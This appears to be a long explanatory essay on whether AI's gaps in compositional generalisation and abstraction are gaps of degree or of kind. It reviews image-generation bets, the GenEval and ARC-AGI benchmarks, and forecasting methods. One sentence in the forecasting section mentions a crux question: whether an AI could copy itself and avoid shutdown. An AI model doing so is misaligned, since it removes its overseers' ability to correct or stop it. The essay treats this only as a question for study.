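Increasing training data or model size has had mixed results. *-CFQ* (2020) found that questions requiring new combinations remained difficult at every size of training set, though more data kept helping. According to *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023), a 2022 study by Qiu and colleagues found that larger models did no better, or even worse, after fine-tuning on a task of this type. Larger models did better when they learned from examples in the prompt instead, but smaller fine-tuned models still beat them.

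Variety in the training data seems to matter more than quantity. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tested whether image models could recognise familiar properties in new combinations. Accuracy was 27% to 95% lower than on combinations the models had seen. Accuracy improved when the researchers increased the number of different concepts without adding data.

*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) offers similar evidence. A simulated learner practised a third of the possible commands and then tried the rest. It succeeded on 85.1% of the new commands when the vocabulary had 6 verbs, 6 adjectives and 5 nouns, but on 29% when it had 4 verbs, 4 adjectives and 3 nouns. The smaller vocabulary also gave the learner fewer commands to practise, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a more varied vocabulary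 from the effect of more practice.

If variety matters rather than size, ordinary scaling may still help because larger collections of text or pictures usually contain more combinations. It will help less with combinations that are rare everywhere. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) extends Lake and Baroni's training method to spatial puzzles. Willkomm and colleagues report that when its training left out examples combining two steps, accuracy on combinations of three steps fell from 87% to 21%.

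General-purpose language models have had a great deal of varied training, but GPT-4 still scored only 58% on Lake and Baroni's invented languages, according to Goodale and Mascarenhas. People scored 80.7%. However, GPT-4 is now an old model and had no special training for the task.

### The bet about pictures

The best-known public test of compositionality used AI-generated pictures. In June 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw nearly anything but often mixed up the parts of a description. Alexander thought a slightly better language model would solve most of these problems, probably within months. A commenter called Vitor replied that the failures showed DALL-E 2 lacked an internal model of the world. Vitor wrote that truly solving the problem "seems AI-complete to me", meaning as hard as building human-level AI.

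They bet $100 on it. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, from Alexander's blog, gives the terms. On 1 June 2025, the best image model available would try to draw five scenes:

- in stained glass, a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth
- in oils, a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat
- as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
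- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
- as pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball in his hands

The model would get ten attempts at each scene. Alexander would win if the model got every detail right in at least one attempt for at least three of the five scenes. Gwern would settle any disagreement.

DALL-E 2 had scored zero. It often drew all the right things but combined them in a more usual way, such as by putting the lipstick on the astronaut. In September 2022, Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* reported that Google's Imagen had drawn the cat, llama and basketball scenes correctly. Imagen would not generate people, so Alexander had replaced them with robots.

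Many readers disagreed, and the data-labelling company Surge AI asked ten of its workers to judge the pictures. The cat was the only one they clearly accepted. They split evenly over whether the llama had a bell on its tail, and none of them thought the robot looked like a farmer. The company also asked workers to guess the prompts from the pictures. Nobody mentioned lipstick, and everyone who described the raven scene said the bird was on the robot's head. Asking people to guess the prompt is a good way to check a generous judge, because someone who knows what a picture should contain is more likely to see it. Alexander withdrew his claim.

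| Date | Model | Scenes right | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 (Alexander had claimed 3) | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, confirmed by Gwern |

The scores leave out some of the progress and some of the weakness. In January 2024, DALL-E 3 got the cat scene right in nine of ten pictures and the farmer scene in only two of ten, but both scenes counted as successes. Under the ten-attempt rule, a model that gets a scene right just 7% of the time has about an even chance of passing. GPT-4o got all five scenes right on its first try, which is much stronger evidence than the bet required.

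Vitor conceded. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, Alexander accepted Vitor's complaint and apologised for slightly changing the terms and announcing results without consulting him.

### What Marcus said it left out

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won but called the wager "a stupid bet". The five prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, and a developer could have made extra training pictures to fix these failures. He also thought five similar prompts were far too narrow a test to show that AI had mastered compositionality.

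He said he found half a dozen new failures in less than an hour. In one, he asked GPT-4o for a picture of five characters lined up on a stage: a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a three-headed bear, a child with a donkey in its arms and a doctor holding a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had a wheel.

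Alexander replied that he had already dealt with most of this. His victory post included a harder prompt that GPT-4o got wrong, for a picture of a fox in lipstick holding a basketball and a newspaper, with a raven with a key on its shoulder. He compared the model to a person who has heard a long description once and must keep it all in mind. On contamination, he said it was easy to show that GPT-4o could draw other scenes of about the same difficulty.

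Marcus's own article supports him on that point. GPT-4o had correctly drawn a nightclub scene in which a scientist balanced a red basketball on a blue frisbee. That scene wasn't one of the bet's prompts, so memorising those prompts can't be the whole explanation, though we can't tell from a few successes how often the model fails.

The two sets of results are also less contradictory than they seem. Each scene in the bet has about eight parts, counting objects, properties, relations and style, while Marcus's has about fifteen. Suppose a model gets each part right 90% of the time, independently. It will draw an eight-part scene correctly 43% of the time and succeed at least once in ten attempts more than 99% of the time. It will draw a fifteen-part scene correctly only 21% of the time, and it has a 40% chance of failing four times in a row. The same model could easily win Alexander's bet and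 fail Marcus's test.

But length probably wasn't the only thing that made Marcus's prompt harder. The errors he described in his first picture all involved unusual numbers of arms, heads or wheels. The model may have particular trouble with things that contradict the usual patterns in its training data. If so, that also made the prompt harder. Since the prompt was both longer and more unusual, we can't tell from it alone which mattered more.

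### Newer models and harder pictures

*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark, comes closer to separating these explanations. A program makes its 800 prompts by combining objects, colours, materials, numbers and relations at random. One asks for four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows. Each prompt has between three and ten parts, with 100 prompts for each number of parts. When people judged pictures from eight models, the best model got every part right on only 35.8% of the prompts, and models generally did worse as the number of parts rose. The models had most trouble with counting, positions and actions such as chasing.

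If every part were equally hard and errors were independent, a score of 35.8% would mean the model gets about 84% of individual parts right. It would draw about 60% of three-part scenes correctly and 18% of ten-part scenes. Errors on individual parts would then explain the score, without any special difficulty in combining them.

Kamath and colleagues also found that the automatic marker in the original GenEval, which had simpler prompts, had become unreliable. It gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 75.4%, while people gave the same pictures 93.1%. The marker had been fairly accurate for 2023 models, but it scored newer ones incorrectly because their pictures looked different. Part of the apparent gap was therefore a marking error.

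Developers have since started training for GenEval 2. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) describes a set of 50,000 practice prompts for it, kept separate from the official 800. This keeps the test items out of training, but a model trained this way will have practised the same type of combination, so its score is weaker evidence of how it handles unfamiliar types.

*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, October 2026) presents 801 prompts designed to be as hard as possible. One is for a picture of 23 dice that add up to 131, and another is for a compass needle that points at the setting sun. The strict score counts only pictures that meet every requirement.

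| System | Strict score, all prompts | Strict score, prompts that contradict common sense |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 (the image model in GPT-4o) | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 10.2 | 14.0 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 23.0 |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 23.9 | 27.8 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, after GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites the prompt | 33.0 | 33.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing by writing code | 40.5 | 38.4 |

OpenAI's image models improved with each release, including on prompts that contradict common sense, which are the most similar to Marcus's five-legged dog. But even the best system failed most of the prompts. Many of the prompts also require arithmetic or factual knowledge, so the scores don't measure compositionality alone.

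Rewriting the prompts raised GPT-Image-2.5's score from 6.5 to 55.8 on tasks such as the dice, where the system has to work something out before it draws. The image model hadn't changed, so much of its trouble there was with planning, which fits Alexander's guess that better planning would help. On spatial reasoning, however, the score fell from 18.4 to 12.5, so planning in words doesn't help with every task.

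Nobody seems to have published a retest of Marcus's five characters on 2026 models. The nearest thing is a picture Willison (2026) posted in April, made by ChatGPT Images 2.0, of a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle. Marcus had used "horse rides astronaut" in 2022 as an example of what image models got wrong. The new picture is impressive, but it is a single example, and the basic idea had been public for four years.

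### A better test

A better test would use a program to combine parts at random, as GenEval 2 and the earlier *ConceptMix* (2024) do, so that nobody picks the prompts by hand. The tester should generate the prompts after the model's release and keep them private to prevent contamination.

The tester should then raise the number of parts step by step, with many prompts at each level. Judges should score each part as well as the whole picture, and preferably describe the picture before they see the prompt. Prompts for ordinary and strange combinations should be equally long, so that the tester can compare a dog with five legs to a dog with a red collar.

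The scores for single parts give a baseline. If errors are independent, the share of pictures that are entirely right should fall like this:

| Parts in the prompt | 90% of parts right | 95% of parts right | 99% of parts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% |

If the gap is a difference of degree, larger models of the same design should move towards the right-hand column, and performance on strange combinations should improve along with performance on ordinary ones. If it is a difference of kind, performance on whole pictures should stay far below the baseline however large the model gets, or performance on strange combinations should stay far behind performance on ordinary ones until someone trains the model on them. Willkomm and colleagues found that their small network got the parts right and the whole wrong, which is the first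 of these two patterns. If larger models did the same at every size, that would be good evidence for Marcus's view.

People should take the test too, arranging ready-made figures because most people draw badly. One group could keep the description in front of them, and another could hear it only once. If Alexander's comparison with memory is right, the second group's scores should fall as the number of parts rises, much as the model's do. The model should also improve if it can draw in stages and check each stage against the prompt. If it still fails on short descriptions that people remember easily, memory isn't the explanation.

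Marcus predicted in 2025 that failures like those he found would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, because of limits inherent in language models. The GenOlympiad scores suggest he will probably be right about the failures. But Alexander also expects models to fail on sufficiently complicated prompts, at least until they can plan, so finding more failures wouldn't show which of them is right about the cause. It would be more informative for each of them to predict how many parts a fresh prompt must have before the best model fails half the time, because tests of GPT-4o's successor could then prove one of them wrong.

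## Abstraction benchmarks: what closed the gap and whether it reopens

When GPT-4o drew Alexander's five scenes, nobody outside OpenAI could say how much similar material it had been trained on. The AI researcher François Chollet thinks this problem spoils most tests of intelligence. In 2019 he distinguished skill, which is how well a system does a task, from skill acquisition, which is how efficiently it learns a new one. A developer can make a system skilled at a task by giving it enough training data. Two students may get the same mark in French, one after a year of lessons and the other after ten years in Paris, but you can't tell from the mark which of them would learn Japanese faster.

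Chollet designed a benchmark called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, to measure the second thing. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be to fill every closed outline with yellow and leave the open outlines empty. Every task has its own rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help. The rules rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside, which children typically have before the age of four, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

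More data may teach a model a skill it lacks, but if the model is bad at acquiring skills, more data may only add to the skills it has. Chollet thought this gap in the ability to acquire skills was one of kind for models that developers only made bigger.

### ARC-AGI-1 and the argument over o3

For four years the scores supported him. GPT-3 got 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o got 5% in 2024, after an enormous increase in scale. A much cruder program had already won the first public contest in 2020 with a score of about 20%, by trying combinations of hand-written grid operations until one fitted the examples (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

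In 2024 the best score in the annual contest rose from 33% to 55.5%, according to ARC Prize (2024), the organisation that Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded to run it. The main advance was test-time training, which briefly trains a model on the examples in each task before it answers. Entrants to a second leaderboard could use the largest commercial models and a thousand times as much computing power, but progress there was about the same.

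That year the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Chollet why the best language model wouldn't saturate the test within a year. Chollet said only experiments could settle it, but he doubted scaling language models would be enough. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with much more computing power per task. The first result cost about $200 a task and the second over $1,000, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025).

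The o3 results are consistent with both views. A difference of degree would explain why letting the model work for longer halved its failures, and o3 was still a language model that wrote text one token at a time. But four years of scaling had raised the score by just five percentage points, and it rose sharply only after OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, as one would expect if the difference were one of kind.

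They were talking about different classes of system. For language models that can reason before they answer, the gap was one of degree, since more running time nearly closed it. It may still be one of kind for models that answer at once. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that even the newest of these models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, but gives no scores. OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on three quarters of the public training tasks, so practice with the format may explain some of the jump.

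Very small networks later showed that size wasn't necessary. ARC Prize gave its top paper award for 2025 to the Tiny Recursive Model, which has about 7 million parameters, roughly 1/25,000 as many as GPT-3. It keeps a draft answer and separate working notes, and revises both repeatedly. It got about 45% on ARC-AGI-1. Another winner, CompressARC, learned from one puzzle at a time, with no other training data, and got between 20% and 34%. These networks only solve ARC puzzles, so they don't match GPT-4o's general ability. Their results show that a suitable method can replace a vast amount of scale on this test, though more scale might also have worked.

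### ARC-AGI-2

The foundation released a harder version in March 2025. The format was the same, but the tasks required several steps or several rules at once. People took about 300 seconds on a typical task, compared with 30 on the first version.

o3 got 3%, as the title of a forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, announced. It was tempting to conclude that the gap had reopened and that o3 had never really learned to reason about new puzzles. But people also found the new tasks much harder, so a fall in the score fits either view. What happened next was more informative.

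| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| December 2025 | Contest winner, a 4-billion-parameter model | 24% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro inside a system that revises its answers | 54% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |

The December 2025 figures come from ARC Prize's review of that year, and the last two from ARC Prize's *Results*.

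Training aimed at the test was probably one of several things that changed at once. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles in the ARC style, solve them, keep the solutions that a program confirms, and train on those. Repeating this millions of times would cover most of the kinds of puzzle a private test could contain. The foundation believes something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. As evidence, it cites a line of reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched the numbers 3 and 6 to green and magenta. ARC tasks use the same colours for those numbers, but the prompt gave only numbers and didn't mention ARC.

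That shows that the model had seen ARC material, which is unsurprising for a famous public benchmark, but not how much the exposure raised its score. Chollet's distinction between having a skill and being able to acquire new ones matters here, because a model that has practised on a million similar puzzles may have learned to solve them without getting any better at acquiring other skills.

The contest results also suggest a mixture of causes. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won in December 2026 with 91.25% on hidden tasks, up from the previous year's 24.03%, and that three other teams passed the 85% mark the organisers had set for the main prize. All the winning systems can run offline. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, described another leading entry, which scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard. In that entry, several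 copies of an open model each wrote and tested programs for a puzzle, and a further step examined their solutions and revised the answer. Frieder attributed the result to many design and training choices and found no single component that accounted for it.

### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 the foundation replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to experiment to find out what the keys do and how to win. Later levels combine things the player learned in earlier ones. Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation made the other 110 harder and deliberately different from the public ones.

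A system gets credit for a level according to how many actions it needed:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

with a cap on the credit for beating people. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels also count for more. A model that plays the first of five levels as well as people do, then gets stuck, earns only a fifteenth of the marks for that game. Much like exact-match scoring, this rule makes a weak player look hopeless.

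ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, but an ordinary visitor to the testing centre would probably have scored well below that. The 100% figure means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed it. The baseline for a level is roughly the median among those who finished it, so it excludes people who gave up.

The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In May, ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 replays to find out why newer models were doing no better, and published the results in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The models often noticed what a key did without working out what it was for. In a game labelled cd82, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth move that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target picture. Models also mistook new games for Tetris,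 Frogger or Breakout, and sometimes won a level by luck and carried a false theory into the next level.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of cd82. No leading model had got past the first level in the official test, which had looked like good evidence for Marcus's complaint that language models lack a model of the world.

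### How much of the score came from the harness

The two settings affect what information a model retains. The standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after every move and keeps only whatever notes the model writes in its visible reply, so the model has to reconstruct its earlier reasoning from those notes. OpenAI's harness keeps the private reasoning and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

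ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, under both conditions in September. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the second kind, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, far higher than its score at maximum effort without the adapter.

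News reports compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in July. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) correctly points out that the two scores came from different harnesses, but its headline overstates the harness's role. OpenAI estimated that Sol would have scored roughly 30% with the better harness, according to a sentence from its scorecard that intenex quoted on a discussion forum. With that estimate, there are figures for all four combinations of model and harness.

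| Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 30% (estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Changing the harness added about 22 points for Sol and 37 for Astra. Switching from Sol to Astra added 55 points with the standard harness and about 70 with the other harness. The model therefore mattered more, although neither change alone would have brought the score close to 100%. Claude Opus 5 had reached 30% in late July, before ARC Prize began to report adapter results, so scores were already climbing quickly without adapters.

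The adapter seems to me the fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their reasoning after each move. It also contains no advice about the games. Other harnesses give the model much more help. One from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another, which is why the foundation originally kept harnesses off its official leaderboard.

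In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way, compared with 13.33% in the official test. But the public games were easier, and anyone could study them. When a game scored below 80, the researchers also reran it at a higher setting and kept the better result, so reruns could only raise the total.

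None of this shows whether scale closed the gap between Sol and Astra, and OpenAI hasn't explained what it changed. The best indirect evidence is again from the contest, where Frieder's agent scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 using a single graphics card. The agent tested its ideas in short bursts of moves and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected theories and reusable scripts. Its underlying model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, has 176 billion parameters before compression, almost exactly as many as GPT-3, which got nothing right on the easiest version of ARC. Parameter count clearly wasn't the obstacle, but total computing power might have been, since developers now train models of that size on far more data.

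### The prediction about efficiency

The test's designers made the clearest failed prediction in this history. Before the launch, they expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines. They thought an AI might finish a game but would need much more trial and error than a person.

Astra, using the adapter at maximum effort, took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize itself reported that the hypothesis had failed and described the pattern as nearly binary. Once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. Brute-force methods still waste moves, as the designers expected.

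This was a good prediction because it named a measurement and could fail. It also concerned what Chollet had said separates intelligence from skill. But there are two reasons not to read too much into the size of Astra's lead. The test counts moves and ignores thinking, so a model can consider hundreds of possibilities before making a move. And the human players earned a bonus for completing games but nothing extra for using fewer moves, so they had little reason not to press a key just to see what it did. The result shows that Astra can learn these games from less experience than most people used, but not how few moves people would need if they were trying to save them.

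Astra took notes in a shorthand it invented for each game, which may help explain why it did so well. One entry, "extend 8 to 3; retract 10 to 2", described an ordered series of changes to coloured mechanisms. In another test, where it could run code, it wrote a program to navigate a maze, then added rules for fighting guards and predicting patrols.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found this "extraordinarily vindicating". It supports his view that symbolic models of the world are useful, but it weakens his claim that language models can't have them without help from a different sort of system, because Astra appears to have built its own in writing. Marcus anticipated this objection, noting that outsiders don't know what is inside Astra and that the important question is how robust the ability is. I don't think the ARC scores can answer that.

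### Chollet's forecasts

Chollet's forecasts were better than those of many of his opponents on scaling. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he had been saying that simple scaling was finished and that the field was moving towards systems that work out solutions to new problems much as programmers do. In the abstract of his talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) wrote that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". Yet when asked in February 2026 how long ARC-AGI-3 would last, he said about a year. He added that if the big laboratories targeted it directly, as he believed they had done with ARC-AGI-2, "numbers will go up fast".

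After Astra he wrote that progress had been "about 2x faster than I anticipated" and that its speed would surprise a lot of people. Posters in intenex's thread quote both statements. He believed that pretraining alone would never close the gap, but he still expected it to close within a year because he thought the missing methods had arrived. It closed about six months sooner than he expected, an error in the direction that someone who sees the gap as a difference of degree would have hoped for.

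His forecast is hard to reconcile with the designers' hypothesis. A model can't score near 100% on ARC-AGI-3 unless it matches human action efficiency, so anyone who expected models to solve the benchmark within a year must also have expected the dividing line to disappear by then.

The forecast came with a condition about targeting, and we can't tell whether it applied. The foundation did not report that Astra showed anything like Gemini's knowledge of the colours. But a company could generate thousands of imitation games as easily as puzzles, and the foundation warned of this in its paper. If OpenAI did so, Astra's success would be weaker evidence that it can learn something truly unfamiliar.

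### What it cost

Running Astra with the adapter at its best setting cost $18,817 for the 55 games in the semi-private set, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. That is about $340 a game. Human players got $115 for a 90-minute session, in which they typically tried nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. Before the bonus, that is about $12.78 a game, so Astra cost roughly 27 times as much as a human attempt. Since people often failed, the difference per completed game was smaller. If they completed half the games they tried, each success cost about $31, and Astra was 11 times as expensive.

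ARC Prize also calculated that the electricity a human brain would use costs less than a tenth of a cent per game, which makes Astra about 500,000 times as expensive. But this compares the retail price of a commercial service with the cost of a person's energy alone, so it greatly understates the cost of hiring a person.

The cost gap looks like a difference of degree. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro matched o3's 75% on ARC-AGI-1 for 49 cents a task, about 1/400 of what o3 had cost eleven months earlier. A similar fall would bring the cost of Astra's games below a dollar each. That may not happen, and costs may be harder to cut on the third version of a test than on the first.

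### Why ARC Prize didn't call it AGI

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, declared ARC-AGI-3 saturated on the day the Astra results came out. ARC Prize agreed that the result was a milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", for two main reasons. It had stated at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. And unlike most real work, the games are small, closed worlds with a fixed goal, where the same action always has the same effect. The computer scientist Toby Walsh similarly said in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that the test covers one specific part of intelligence and that there may never be a single test for all of it.

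ARC Prize raised the objection before any model passed, so by the standard that applies to the Turing test, this isn't an evasion. But it does limit what the series can tell us. The foundation says it aims to measure the "residual gap" between AI and people, which it calls a moving target by definition. It looks for tasks that people can do and current models can't. As long as such tasks exist, it can make another benchmark, and the first scores will be low. Those low scores therefore don't support the view that the gap is one of kind.

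### Whether the gap reopens

If each new version exposed the same weakness, every apparent success would have been an illusion. Using the contest's own threshold of 85% as the pass mark, AI systems passed each of the three versions sooner after its release than the one before.

| Version | Release | First known score above 85% | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | December 2024, o3 | about five years |
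| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | June 2026 at the latest, Claude Fable 5 | 15 months or less |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | September 2026, GPT-6 Astra with adapter | under six months |

The trend is real, but the table exaggerates it. Few people worked on ARC at first. The 2020 contest had a prize fund of $20,000 and drew 913 teams, while the 2026 contests offered $2 million and drew 8,466. The foundation also released three of the ARC-AGI-3 games as a preview in July 2025, and counting from then, the third version lasted over 13 months, almost as long as the second. No model has beaten ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness. By December 2026 the best score with that harness was 81.2%, from Claude Fable 5.2, according to Faisal. GPT-6.2 Astra got 70.3%, although it scored 100% with the adapter.

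I still expect the next version to be solved faster than the first was, but I wouldn't extrapolate a date from three intervals.

It is easier to check whether the new versions measure the same ability as the old ones, because many models have taken both of the two most recent versions. These scores are from ARC Prize.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
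| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.2% | 35.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% |

If the games tested the same ability as the puzzles at a higher level, models with higher puzzle scores should also score higher on the games. But the model with the best puzzle score here has the second-worst game score, and two models with almost the same puzzle score are 70 points apart on the games. The last column mixes harnesses, which explains some of the spread but probably not all of it. Tripling Inkling's score, as OpenAI's settings did for GPT-5.6, would still leave it below 8%. Exploring an unknown game therefore seems to be partly a separate ability from working out a rule on a page, and the low scores of March 2026 exposed a new gap without reopening the old one.

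The old gaps have stayed closed. Leading models now get 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and over 90% on ARC-AGI-2. Chen's 91.25% was on puzzles that nobody outside the organisation had seen, which counts against the idea that models had just learned the published ones. It is weaker evidence of how models would do on a different type of puzzle, because the hidden puzzles resemble the public ones.

ARC-AGI-4 is due in the first quarter of 2027 and will test what its designers call the invention gap, meaning tasks that require new ideas. This would be the third ability the ARC tests have measured, or perhaps the fourth. A test from a different organisation now measures something closer to Chollet's original idea by having models play the same board game ten times to see whether they improve. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three models, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4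 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, were the first to improve substantially. Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026, two months after Astra had learned nearly all of ARC's games on its first try.

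## Turning the observations into a forecast

Tests like the ARC benchmarks mostly provide evidence about whether a gap is one of degree or of kind. To predict when the gap will close, a forecaster also has to estimate how long that would take in each case.

### From an observation to a probability

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is on one view than on the other. As an illustration, suppose a larger model solves fresh problems that a smaller model of the same design couldn't. A forecaster had given this a probability of 0.6 if the gap is one of degree and 0.2 if it is one of kind, so the ratio is 3. The forecaster then multiplies:

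new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Someone who thought the two views equally likely started with odds of 1 to 1 and now has odds of 3 to 1, or a 75% probability that the gap is one of degree. Someone who started at 30% moves to 56%.

If the larger model fails, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.8, their ratio is a half, and the first forecaster drops from 50% to 33%. This forecaster gives success a probability of 0.4, so the two possible updated forecasts, weighted by how likely each result is, average to the original 50%. If they averaged to anything else, the forecaster would expect to move in a particular direction and should change the forecast now.

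The two probabilities are judgements, so it helps to try other values. If success had a probability of 0.4 on the kind view, the forecaster would move only to 60%. Ratios from independent observations multiply, so two successes with a ratio of 3 would take even odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. But observations often aren't independent. When one model sets records on two similar benchmarks in the same week, the second record adds very little evidence, because the first made it likely on either view.

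### Mixing the two forecasts

Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a gap of degree has a 90% chance of closing within three years. A gap of kind closes when somebody finds a suitable method, and such methods turn up at an average rate r of 0.15 a year, or about one every seven years. The chance of at least one within t years is

1 − e^(−r × t)

which is 36% for three years. Someone who is 70% confident that the gap is one of degree should forecast 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 36%, or about 74%. Someone who is 30% confident should forecast about 52%. The table shows what happens at other rates.

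| Average wait for a suitable method | Forecast at 70% confidence in degree | Forecast at 30% confidence in degree |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 67% | 37% |
| About 7 years | 74% | 52% |
| 2 years | 86% | 81% |

At the middle rate, the whole dispute makes a difference of 22 percentage points to the forecast. But a sceptic who stays at 30% and only shortens their estimate of the wait from 20 years to 2 raises their forecast by 44 points.

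Few people try to estimate this rate, and history gives only a rough idea of it. A good training method for networks with hidden layers came 17 years after *Perceptrons*. Models trained to reason at length came about five years after ARC-AGI-1. The scratchpad appeared a year before anyone proved that transformers needed something like it, so it adds no waiting time. That makes three methods in 22 years, or about 0.14 a year. Including gaps that are still open would lower the rate, since all three of these closed. But far more people and money go into finding new methods now than in 1969, which should raise it.

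### Choosing the questions in advance

The Forecasting Research Institute has run two projects to find questions whose answers would change people's minds about whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. The same methods would work for capability gaps.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In 2023, eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered fairly soon and would change somebody's estimate. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

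Rosenberg and colleagues measured questions in two ways. The value of information is how much a person can expect the answer to change their belief. The value of discrimination is how much the answer should change the disagreement between two people. A question can score high on the first measure and low on the second if the answer would move both people's beliefs the same distance in the same direction.

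One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Progress in many AI capabilities didn't seem to be a strong crux. Sometimes a participant's best clue to whether they would change their mind was whether their peers did.

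Even a good question usually resolves only a small part of a disagreement. Suppose two people are 70% and 30% confident that a gap is one of degree, and both accept the illustrative probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2. If the larger model succeeds, they move to 88% and 56%. If it fails, they move to 54% and 18%. On average, their 40-point disagreement shrinks to about 34 points. But three independent successes would move the person who started at 30% to 92%, so it makes sense to agree on several questions at once.

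For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking them to name events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change their estimate of the risk. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and what they would believe about the risk if it did or didn't happen.

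Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Even a famous test can be a poor crux. One of the popular questions was a public bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on whether a machine would pass the Turing test. Its answer had 0.27% of the greatest possible value of information, compared with 6.34% for the best question from the interviews.

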